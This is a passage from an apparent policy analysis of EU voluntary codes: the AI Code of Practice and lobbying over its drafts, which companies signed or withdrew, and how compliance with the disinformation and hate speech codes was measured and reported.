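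The imbalance seems to have grown towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director in the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. Their article is an opinion piece that does not name the companies or describe the meetings. If the account is accurate, those companies could object to final wording that almost none of the other participants had seen.

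The campaign groups also object to the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, one, Wavestone, was a Microsoft partner, another belonged to Accenture, and the third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had the largest US technology companies among its paying members. The two groups took the matter to the Ombudsman in June 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

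Christoph Demmke, a professor who has studied EU conflict-of-interest rules, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants. The risk depends on what they did. Arranging meetings poses little risk, but sources said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting, and a careless or biased summary could obscure or omit an argument.

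### What changed between drafts

On access, then, the companies clearly had an advantage. Whether they used it successfully varies from clause to clause.

Campaign groups put the most stress on a change to the rules on discrimination. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the "systemic risks" that companies had to assess, rather than in a weaker category of additional risks. Google and Microsoft asked in lobby papers for this assessment to become optional. The third draft, from March 2025, made the change they wanted. A company would have to consider discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and if the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". Corporate Europe Observatory takes the identical wording of the two companies' requests as proof that they coordinated, but both may instead have copied a text from a trade association.

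The drafters had at least an arguable public reason. The AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate on a large scale. The Act covers discrimination separately in its rules for high-risk systems, including those employers use to select staff. But the definition of systemic risk also expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and a business that buys access to a model may be unable to remove a bias that arose in training.

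Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act took this second view of the drafts as a whole. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the law. The final text falls between the two positions. It does not list discrimination among the four risks that every signatory must examine, but it requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

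Companies gained more on copyright. Earlier drafts called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that companies obtained from others. The third draft replaced this with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. Google and Microsoft had argued that the original measures would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law. That is a legitimate legal argument, but it does not obviously justify so many changes in the companies' favour. Of the clauses compared here, the copyright measures come closest to meeting all three conditions for capture.

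According to a non-profit representative who followed the negotiations, companies also opposed external evaluation, though far less strongly than they opposed the copyright rules. The requirement stayed in the final text, with exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that find no qualified evaluator. Those exceptions could become important in practice, but if industry had fully captured the process, external testing would probably have been optional.

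The third draft weakened companies' commitments to publish how they respect authors' refusals to have their work used for training. The final Safety and Security chapter also requires public summaries of safety documents only in some cases. The public has more reason to accept secrecy about safety than about copyright, because a detailed account of a model's dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. But a company could leave out those details and still publish a summary.

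Whistleblower protection also became weaker. Earlier drafts contained provisions on it, but the final text refers only to the existing EU directive, as Soder and Prović point out. The directive probably would not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, so this change may matter more for safety than the copyright changes. But without a record of companies asking for it, the change does not pass the test for capture.

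Where the text did move towards the companies' positions, lobbying is only one possible explanation. After criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised in February 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The Commission was also pursuing deregulation more broadly, and the Trump administration had threatened tariffs over European measures against US technology companies. The US Mission to the EU later sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code, as Euronews (2025) reported at the end of April. The letter came too late to affect the third draft but could have affected the final one.

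Nemitz and Oueslati suggest how commercial and political pressure may have reinforced each other. They write that some EU officials measured the Code's success by whether large US companies signed it, so a company could gain concessions by threatening not to sign. Meta announced its refusal months before the text was final. *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a civil society representative involved in the process who described the same incentive, saying that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so its drafters would offer enough to get them. Any voluntary code creates this kind of pressure, however independent its drafters are.

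The evidence supports a finding of weak capture on copyright and perhaps on discrimination, but not of strong capture. The final Code still requires outside testing, which the Act's wording does not, and adds specific deadlines and safeguards to the Act's general duties on incident reporting and cybersecurity.

### The complaint that the Code goes too far

Companies described the same drafts as too strict. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobby paper, and Microsoft and Google said in papers that the draft's requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

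The complaint combines two claims, that the Code is more detailed than the Act and that it creates duties with no basis in the Act. The first is not a good objection, because any useful code has to be more detailed than the law it explains. The Code can therefore specify 20 business days of testing even though the Act never mentions them. The second would be a stronger objection if true. External evaluation is the most plausible example, since Article 55 requires adversarial testing without saying that outsiders must do it. However, companies may stay outside the Code and show in another way that their testing is adequate.

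Bengio and Nuria Oliver, another working group chair, defended the first draft in late 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes their argument that developers, most of them from outside Europe, would have to follow "some basic rules" and reduce risks that they are uniquely placed to address. They were responding to the criticism that the Code was too demanding, before the opposite criticism had become prominent.

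The official answer to the companies, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, was that the Code is guidance on existing obligations and neither creates new ones nor extends old ones. The Commission's main reply to the opposite charge was its August 2025 opinion that the Code is adequate.

The Commission had organised the drafting, so it was not a disinterested judge of the Code. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* mentions a later Ombudsman inquiry into possible differences between the Act and the Code, including on reporting energy consumption. When Anjinho closed an inquiry on general-purpose models and energy in October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to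 fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). This casts doubt on the idea that the Code always asks for more than the law, at least on energy.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies can still influence the Code now that the text is final. Signatories discuss how to apply it in the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up and the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, a document called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. In that respect the Taskforce is more open than JTC 21.

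Such a body is useful because it lets the AI Office give the same answer to two companies that disagree about what counts as a "similarly safe" model. It also lets companies tell the office when a required test has stopped working, which may happen often in such a fast-changing field.

The Code's requirements could weaken while its text stays the same. For example, if the Taskforce came to accept that updates to existing models usually need only five business days of testing instead of 20, companies would have a lighter duty. Because "best practice" in the Code depends on what providers accept, the companies in the Taskforce also supply much of the practice against which the AI Office will judge them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the wide discretion the rules leave to companies, together with industry's role in writing standards, could also weaken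 the constraints on AI agents, which act with little human supervision.

This would be harder to detect than a change between drafts. Signatories have regular access to the AI Office by design, but outsiders can tell whether an interpretation has changed only if they know what it was before and why the Office changed it.

The Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8, the only detailed interpretation so far, is some evidence against capture. It favours a reading based on purpose, which gives companies less leeway than a literal one. But a single report on company organisation is little evidence of how the office will treat questions that could cost companies more, such as how much testing is enough.

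Other groups can put their views to the AI Office through the AI Act Advisory Forum, which held its second meeting on 16 November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected one co-chair for non-commercial interests, from the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and one for commercial interests, from a Portuguese AI company. The AI Office briefed the forum on its enforcement work. A forum with such a broad remit is unlikely to follow every discussion about testing periods or safe reference models, so it would help if the AI Office published the interpretations it reaches with signatories and its reasons for them.

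## Which companies sign, refuse and withdraw

Any company can refuse to sign a code or withdraw later, however much influence companies have over its text. Twitter left the disinformation code, few industries have produced a data protection code, and Meta has stayed out of the AI Code. A code's reach depends on such choices, which mostly follow from what each company would gain or lose by signing.

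### What a company weighs

A company that trains advanced models has to meet the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code, so it needs to know whether signing makes that easier. In its answers for prospective signatories, the European Commission promises "increased trust" and an easier way to demonstrate compliance. It expects companies that don't sign to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" against the Code's measures, and says they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

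Reputation can be a reason to sign or to refuse. Signing may reassure customers, and refusing attracts press coverage. But the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so a US company that refused could expect some sympathy from US officials.

The drawbacks of signing include having to carry out the measures and being held to a written promise. If a company promises to report certain incidents within two days and takes five, a journalist or an official can show that it broke its promise. Signatories can also still face questions from the Commission. In November 2026, Uuk reports, the Commission asked two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, for more information about recent safety incidents.

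Whether a company signs depends largely on how far its existing practice is from the code. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, already tests its models for 15 business days and hires outside evaluators. Signing would add about a week of testing and some paperwork. A rival that tests for three days and uses no outside evaluators would have to change far more, so it is less likely to sign. But its signature would probably reduce risk more than Larkfield's.

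Companies to which a code barely applies can also sign it easily, because they have little to change. The Commission lets a company sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it has no plans to build a model with systemic risk. A list of signatories can therefore grow long without including the companies the code was written for.

### The disinformation code gains names and loses commitments

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first disinformation code in 2018, together with advertising associations. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The stronger 2022 version started with 34 signatories and had 40 by January 2025, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The organisation, a Berlin non-profit, itself signed in 2023.

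During that growth, Twitter withdrew from the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Many of the other signatories were fact-checkers, research groups and advertising firms. They brought expertise, but their commitments could not reduce disinformation on Twitter.

The four large platform companies that remained then cut what they had promised. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published their new subscription documents, in which each company lists the measures it accepts for each of its services. The code was about to become a DSA benchmark, with yearly audits. Democracy Reporting International compared the documents with those from 2022. It counted 132 measures that a platform could accept, and found that acceptances across 11 services had fallen by 31%, from an average of about 77 measures per service to 53. Added up by company, its figures show large differences:

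| Company | Services | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp | 292 | 253 | −13% |

The 31% drop probably understates how much platforms withdrew. They mostly kept the measures on running the code, such as attending its taskforce, maintaining its website and filing reports. These made up 42% of the average service's commitments in 2022 and 53% in 2025. Excluding them, the average number of commitments per service fell by about 44%. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64%, those on political advertising by 55% and those on support for researchers by 52%. All the platforms dropped a commitment to fund and work with an independent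 body that would vet researchers seeking access to data. However, these counts give every measure equal weight, and some measures may have done little even when platforms accepted them.

Google withdrew Search and YouTube from all the fact-checking measures. It said the commitment was not an "appropriate, relevant and practicable" way for the two services to reduce the risk of disinformation, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*. Google referred to other tools that help users judge what they read, but its subscription document did not name them.

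LinkedIn also left the whole fact-checking chapter, saying the measures were disproportionate to its risks. This is hard to accept given its own 2024 risk assessment, which, as Democracy Reporting International points out, rated election misinformation and related risks as "likely", their severity as "critical" and the overall risk as "high". The assessment also listed work with external fact-checkers among LinkedIn's protections, so the company was apparently willing to use fact-checkers but no longer willing to commit to it in a text that an auditor would check.

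LinkedIn was more open about this when it dropped measures to help users recognise misinformation. It cited "auditing challenges" and said that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague. The complaint has some merit, since two auditors could reasonably disagree about what counts as safe design. But many of the code's measures come with specific indicators, such as how many people saw a media literacy tool, and are easier to audit than the DSA's general duty to reduce risks.

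Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the measures on political advertising because they do not allow political adverts. That is a fair reason to drop rules on how to label such adverts, but a weaker one to stop reporting on how well a ban works, since political actors had evaded TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections.

TikTok kept some fact-checking commitments, but only if other signatories with similar services did the same. The condition makes commercial sense, because a platform that pays for fact-checking when its competitors don't gets no advantage over them, but it also means that TikTok could drop the commitments if a competitor did. YouTube, which competes with TikTok for viewers of short videos, left the fact-checking chapter in the same round, so TikTok could already argue that the condition was not met. Facebook and Instagram kept nearly all of their fact-checking measures,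 but Meta, which had just announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, said that it would continue to assess whether the chapter should apply to them. Democracy Reporting International expected TikTok to follow if Meta left.

In September 2025 TikTok was still in the fact-checking chapter and had not used its condition, according to EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). EFCSN, the European network of fact-checking organisations, has an interest in the matter because many of its members depend on money from platforms. It objects that companies which have dropped large parts of the code still present themselves as signatories. All four companies in the table are still on the list, so their names alone would not have shown that anything changed in January 2025.

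Democracy Reporting International attributes the cuts to the code's new legal role. A signatory with a negative audit finding has to deal with the auditor's recommendations within a month, so every commitment became riskier to keep. The timing and LinkedIn's explanation fit this account, but Donald Trump returned to office in the same week, and Meta's announcement two weeks earlier shows that large platforms were already retreating from fact-checking. Agence Europe notes that platforms accepted the hate speech code's move into the DSA at about the same time. The prospect of legal consequences therefore does not seem enough to drive companies away. It probably led them to reread each promise, and they dropped the ones that were expensive, vague or politically awkward.

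Platforms had done little to carry out some of the commitments they dropped. EFCSN says that some platforms had ignored their fact-checking commitments for years before formally dropping them, and that YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking. In those cases, the new subscription documents described what the platforms did more accurately.

### Why there are so few data protection codes

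The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 40 lets associations write codes that explain how the law applies to their industry. A national data protection authority must approve any code that covers several member states, after an opinion from the board on which all the authorities sit. By the end of 2024, authorities had approved only three such transnational codes. Two, both from 2021, are for cloud computing, and the third is for companies that run clinical trials for others.

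The EU Cloud Code of Conduct attracted many of the largest suppliers, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce and Alibaba Cloud. Amazon's cloud business uses the other cloud code. Companies sign up individual services, so a supplier can put one product under the code and leave another out.

Cloud suppliers have an unusually good reason to join a GDPR code of conduct. The GDPR requires a business that hands personal data to a supplier to choose one that offers "sufficient guarantees", and membership of an approved code counts as evidence of them. A supplier can therefore use its membership to win customers. Most companies that handle personal data have no customers who ask for such evidence.

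Setting up a code of conduct is slow and expensive in every industry. An association has to negotiate a text among its members, get it approved and set up an accredited body to monitor compliance with the code, which the members normally pay for. Membership is only one element a company can use to show that it complies with the law, and an authority can still investigate and fine the company. Many companies can get a similar benefit from standard contracts or a security certificate, without waiting years for a code.

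The AI Code avoided some of these obstacles because the Commission organised the drafting and companies did not have to create a monitoring body. But it may lack the pressure from customers, because most of the safety documents it requires go to the AI Office and a business choosing between two models will learn little from them.

### Who has signed the AI Code

The Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among them. Anthropic also signed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a 27th signatory but accepted only the Safety and Security chapter.

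The number of full signatories rose to 28 and then fell to 21. The European Commission's list of 17 April 2026 included two new model developers, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. By 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the European Commission had one new name, AI Studio Delta, and no longer listed eight others:

- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
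- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

The list was the same on 9 September.

The Commission gave no reason for the departures on its page. The eight may have withdrawn because enforcement was about to begin, or the Commission may have removed organisations that do not provide general-purpose models. The timing fits both explanations. The Code lost more than a quarter of its April signatories, but this had almost no effect on safety because none of the eight is known for training advanced models. Every large developer that had signed in 2025 remained a signatory.

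The remaining 21 include Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, and ServiceNow, which sells business software. Probably only a minority of them have a model with systemic risk. It is more useful to look at which developers of such models are missing from the list.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta is the most important Western company not to sign the Code. It said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Shah reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Meta also said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

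The argument about legal uncertainty can be reasonable, even though a company outside the Code has to work out for itself what the Act requires. The company may prefer its own reading of the four short clauses in Article 55 to a forty-page chapter of commitments that the AI Office will interpret. The argument about scope is easier to understand, but staying out brings only partial relief if the Commission expects a gap analysis against the same measures.

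Meta may also have refused to sign partly because, at the time, it let anyone download the parameters, or weights, of its main models. A developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. However, Mistral AI signed even though it has also published the weights of many of its models.

Meta's refusal to sign became more important in October 2026, when the company said that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Doing so would make little difference to its safety duties, because the AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). If Meta offers such a model in the EU, the AI Office will have to assess one of the most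 capable models on the market without signed commitments to compare it with.

xAI's position is more selective. When it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter, it said that it supported AI safety. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". For the risks in Article 55, xAI has the same commitments on paper as OpenAI or Google.

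Meta and xAI do accept some voluntary commitments. In September 2026 both signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls. Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) describes it as part of a self-regulatory approach. Stan (2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*) writes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

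| Company | EU AI Code | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | All chapters | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | All chapters | Not signed |
| xAI | Safety and Security only | Signed |
| Meta, Nvidia | Not signed | Signed |

Meta seems to object to the contents of the AI Code rather than to all commitments with legal consequences, because it also signed the EU's 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content, which supports binding duties in the AI Act. That code has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Microsoft and Amazon made the opposite choice on the two safety texts, so a company's general attitude to regulation does not reliably predict what it will sign.

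No major Chinese developer has signed the AI Code. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are missing from the European Commission's September 2026 list. The Act applies to them if they place a model on the EU market, but they have less reason to want an easy relationship with the AI Office. Several of them let people download their models for free, and a company with little revenue or staff in Europe has less to fear from a European regulator. Alibaba's cloud business did join the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which helps it sell services to European companies. Commercial incentives may therefore explain Chinese developers' absence from the AI Code better than a general unwillingness to sign European codes.

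### Signing by chapter

Signatories of the disinformation code could accept or drop each measure separately, but the AI Code is less flexible. In July 2025 the Commission confirmed that a company could choose among the AI Code's three chapters but could not rely on the Code for any part it left out (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers told they can opt out*). A company that dislikes outside evaluation cannot drop that measure and keep the rest of the Safety and Security chapter.

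This prevents the kind of erosion that Democracy Reporting International measured in 2025. It also makes signatures easier to interpret, because everyone who signs the Safety and Security chapter accepts the same text, whereas two signatories of the disinformation code could have almost no commitments in common.

The disadvantage of letting companies sign individual chapters is that one serious objection may lead a company to refuse a whole chapter. xAI complained most specifically about copyright, and the separate chapters let it reject those rules while accepting the safety ones. If the Code had been a single package, xAI might not have signed at all. Splitting the Safety and Security chapter further might attract another company or two, but existing signatories could then drop the measures they find most burdensome. That loss seems likely to outweigh the gain, because there are so few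 frontier developers and most of the Western ones have already signed.

A company that signs a chapter can still do less than the text seems to require. The chapter often asks for "appropriate" measures, and a signatory can interpret that word narrowly without changing its formal status. LinkedIn's withdrawal from the fact-checking chapter was recorded in a public document, but the list of signatories would not show that a developer had gradually shortened its tests.

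Companies can also reconsider after signing. The European Commission says that a signatory may withdraw at any time and that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. If the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version. The platforms made their largest cuts to their commitments under the disinformation code at a similar moment, when they had to submit new documents anyway and could avoid the publicity of a separate withdrawal. An update that makes the AI Code stricter would give every developer the same opportunity, and the AI Office would have to decide how much to concede to keep them.

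## What companies report and how performance is measured

The EU's two codes for online platforms collected evidence of signatories' compliance in different ways. Outside organisations tested compliance with the hate speech code by reporting illegal posts to the platforms, while the platforms themselves report on their compliance with the disinformation code. The AI Code also relies mostly on self-reporting, but its most important reports go to a regulator instead of the public.

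### Seven rounds of test notices

Platforms that signed the hate speech code promised to review most notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The Commission checked this through organisations across the EU. For about six weeks, they looked for posts they considered illegal under national law, reported them to the platforms and recorded how the platforms responded.

In the seventh round, in spring 2022, 33 civil society organisations and three public bodies sent 3,634 notices from 21 countries, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). They sent 2,765 through reporting tools open to any user and the other 869 through special channels for "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content.

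The table gives the share of reported posts that the main platforms removed in each round.

| Results published | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 28.3% | 48.5% | 19.1% | – | – |
| May 2017 | 66.5% | 66% | 37.4% | – | – |
| January 2018 | 79.8% | 75% | 45.7% | – | – |
| February 2019 | 82.4% | 85.4% | 43.5% | 70.6% | – |
| June 2020 | 87.6% | 79.7% | 35.9% | 42% | – |
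| October 2021 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 49.8% | 66.2% | 80.1% |
| November 2022 | 69.1% | 90.4% | 45.4% | 58.4% | 60.2% |

In the first round, all three platforms removed less than half of the posts. The average removal rate across all platforms had reached 71% by 2019 and stayed there in 2020. It then fell to 62.5% in 2021, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021), and was 63.6% in 2022. The code may not explain all of the early rise, because in 2017 Germany passed a law that threatened platforms with large fines for leaving clearly illegal posts online.

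Reviews slowed more sharply than removals fell. Platforms reviewed 90.4% of notices within 24 hours in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. The code's target was only a majority, so the Commission still described every company as "on target". With such a low target, a platform could become much slower without breaking its commitment. The decline was visible only because the Commission published the percentages.

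The average removal rate can be misleading. It rose by about one percentage point between 2021 and 2022, although four of the five platforms in the table removed a smaller share than before. The increase came from a jump in YouTube's rate and from a fall in the share of notices sent to Twitter, which had the lowest rate, from 35% to 30%. If each platform had received the same share of notices as in 2021, the average would hardly have changed.

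YouTube's figures went from 79.7% to 58.8% and then to 90.4%. Those swings are too large to be due to chance in samples of 400 to 500 notices. YouTube may have changed how it handled notices, but the organisations chose which posts to report, so they may also have sent it different kinds of content.

### What the removal rate missed

The exercise could not show how much hate speech users encountered. The Commission acknowledged that its figures were not statistically representative of prevalence.

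It also could not detect wrongful removal. The organisations reported only posts they considered illegal, so a platform that deleted everything anyone complained about would have scored 100%. Reporting some lawful posts as a control would have risked getting innocent people's posts deleted.

Some apparent failures were disagreements about the law. Facebook left 30.9% of the reported posts online in 2022 and told the Commission that it disagreed with the organisations in 15.5% of cases. If it left all of those disputed posts online, they made up about half of the posts it did not remove. No court or other independent body decided who was right.

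Ordinary users probably got worse results than the averages suggest. Platforms removed a larger share of posts reported through trusted flagger channels than through the general reporting tools, and the gap grew from 13.5 percentage points in 2021 to 25.4 in 2022. Even the notices sent through the general tools came from people who knew hate speech law well. Most users don't, and their complaints are likely to be less precise.

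A platform could also do well on one measure and badly on another. In 2022 YouTube had the highest removal rate in the table but replied to only 13.5% of notices. Three signatories, Snapchat, Dailymotion and Microsoft, received no notices in the last two rounds, so those rounds produced no evidence about them.

The European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* reports that a revised code, the "Code of conduct+", became part of the DSA system in January 2025. Signatories promise their best efforts to review at least two-thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. At their 2022 review rates, TikTok (91.7%) and YouTube (83.3%) would have met this target, while Facebook (63.8%), Instagram (56.9%) and Twitter (54.3%) would have missed it.

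Signatories also promise to report what they do to reduce the prevalence of hate speech, including their use of automatic detection. This addresses one gap in the old exercise, but it relies on signatories' own reports. The numerical target still applies to notices from expert organisations. It measures how quickly platforms review posts, which is easier to check than whether they decide correctly.

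### The platforms' reports on disinformation

Under the disinformation code, the large platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year. They answer qualitative questions about their policies and tools, and supply service-level indicators, such as the number of times users saw a fact-checking label.

*Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) assessed these reports for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. It covered eight of the code's 44 commitments, on helping users, researchers and fact-checkers, using the January to June 2024 reports on seven services: Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Bing, LinkedIn and TikTok.

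Two reviewers assessed each service with the same list of mostly yes-or-no questions. They checked, for example, whether the company gave the number of labels it had applied in a particular country, and whether they could verify the figure. They then compared their answers and consulted outside sources where these existed. The study rated each company's compliance as low, partial or high:

| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
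|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy (17) | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Tools to identify disinformation (21) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Access to data (26) | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Governance of sensitive data access (27) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| Cooperation with researchers (28) | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Cooperation with fact-checkers (30) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
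| Fact-checks in services (31) | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Information for fact-checkers (32) | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

Only four of the 32 ratings are "high", and one of those, for TikTok's media literacy work, is doubtful because the study's detailed chapter rates the same work as "partial". Microsoft got the lowest rating on every commitment, although Botan and Meyer note that its services have a different risk profile.

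Companies mostly lost marks because they described what they had done but gave few figures by country and little evidence that it had worked. Meta, for instance, described a large network of fact-checkers but gave little evidence of its effects beyond one figure on interrupted reshares and a few engagement statistics. Google did better on fact-checking partly because it reported A/B tests, which compare how users behave when they see different versions of a page.

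The second part of the study was a survey of 91 experts from 25 countries, who rated how useful the platforms' efforts were in practice:

| Area | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for users | Mixed | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Support for fact-checkers | Good | Poor | Good | Very poor |
| Support for researchers | Excellent | Very poor | Good | Poor |

The two sets of ratings sometimes conflict, because a company can report well on a poor tool or poorly on a good one. TikTok scored "high" for data access because it documented its research interface well and published the number of applications by country. But a researcher who used the interface complained that its data did not match data collected directly from the site. Meta scored only "partial" for its report on data access, yet researchers rated its tools highly.

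The survey is weaker evidence than its table makes it appear. It produced only 21 valid responses on support for users, 35 on researchers and 41 on fact-checkers, across seven services. Respondents described both Meta's and Google's research tools as "useful" or "very useful", but the study rated Meta "excellent" and Google "good", apparently because respondents mentioned 17 Meta tools and seven Google ones. The study rated TikTok "poor" on the basis of two mentions.

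Some respondents also had a conflict of interest. They reported 50 fact-checking agreements with the platforms they were rating, and a fact-checker may be reluctant to criticise a client or eager to defend a threatened contract. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, well after the period the reports covered, and overlapped with Meta's announcement that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

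Botan and Meyer acknowledge most of these limits. They relied largely on public information, could verify some companies' claims better than others, and had to make subjective judgments. The study was EDMO's second analysis of the code but the first to combine the platforms' reports with outside checks and an expert survey, so it can't show a trend the way the seven hate speech rounds can.

### Attempts to measure disinformation itself

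The code's structural indicators were supposed to measure more than the platforms' own activity, including, for example, how common disinformation was on each platform. In 2023 the company TrustLab tested some of them in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It searched six platforms for keywords associated with false claims, examined the resulting posts, and found the highest share of disinformation on Twitter.

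This is closer to the hate speech exercise, because an outsider applies the same test to every company. It also estimates prevalence, which the removal rate did not measure. But the results depend on which keywords are chosen and who decides what counts as disinformation, and many users see posts that an algorithm recommends without searching for them. Measuring prevalence properly would require a representative sample of what people see, which is hard to get without the platforms' data.

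The first reports since the code became a DSA benchmark appeared on 24 March 2026 and cover July to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), they include chapters on the war in Ukraine and on elections, data on how platforms carried out their measures, and changes to policies, tools and partnerships. Most of this information is still about activity, though independent auditors now check whether signatories keep their commitments.

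These reports are hard to compare with earlier ones because the platforms dropped many of their commitments in January 2025. The reports for late 2025 leave out the dropped commitments, so they may look more complete than the reports for 2024.

### What outsiders can check about AI companies

Under the AI Code, companies send their full Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office, while the public sees at most summaries of the Frameworks and Model Reports.

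Other sources often give the public more information. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, where developers made voluntary safety commitments. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Many companies also publish a "system card" with test results when they release a model. In July 2026 OpenAI also set out how its practices align with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but this too was the company's own account.

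An outsider can verify from such documents what a company promises in its framework and whether it promises less in a new version. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests. An outside evaluator can confirm that it tested a model, if its contract allows that. But outsiders generally can't check whether a company spent 20 business days on its tests, encrypted its model parameters or told the AI Office everything it knew.

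The public can't easily find out whether a company has reported an incident. OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. This became public because a Commission spokesperson confirmed it to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The number of reports would also be a poor measure of safety, because the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that one recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

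The AI Office sees far more, but it may still struggle to compare companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that the Code sets the stages at which companies must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. Lena's examples include OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

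Choices like this can change a result considerably. Suppose a model completes 40 out of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails at 30. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. OpenAI disclosed that it counts refusals as successes, which is the cautious method, but a regulator who compared its 70% with a competitor's 40% would wrongly conclude that two identical models had different capabilities.

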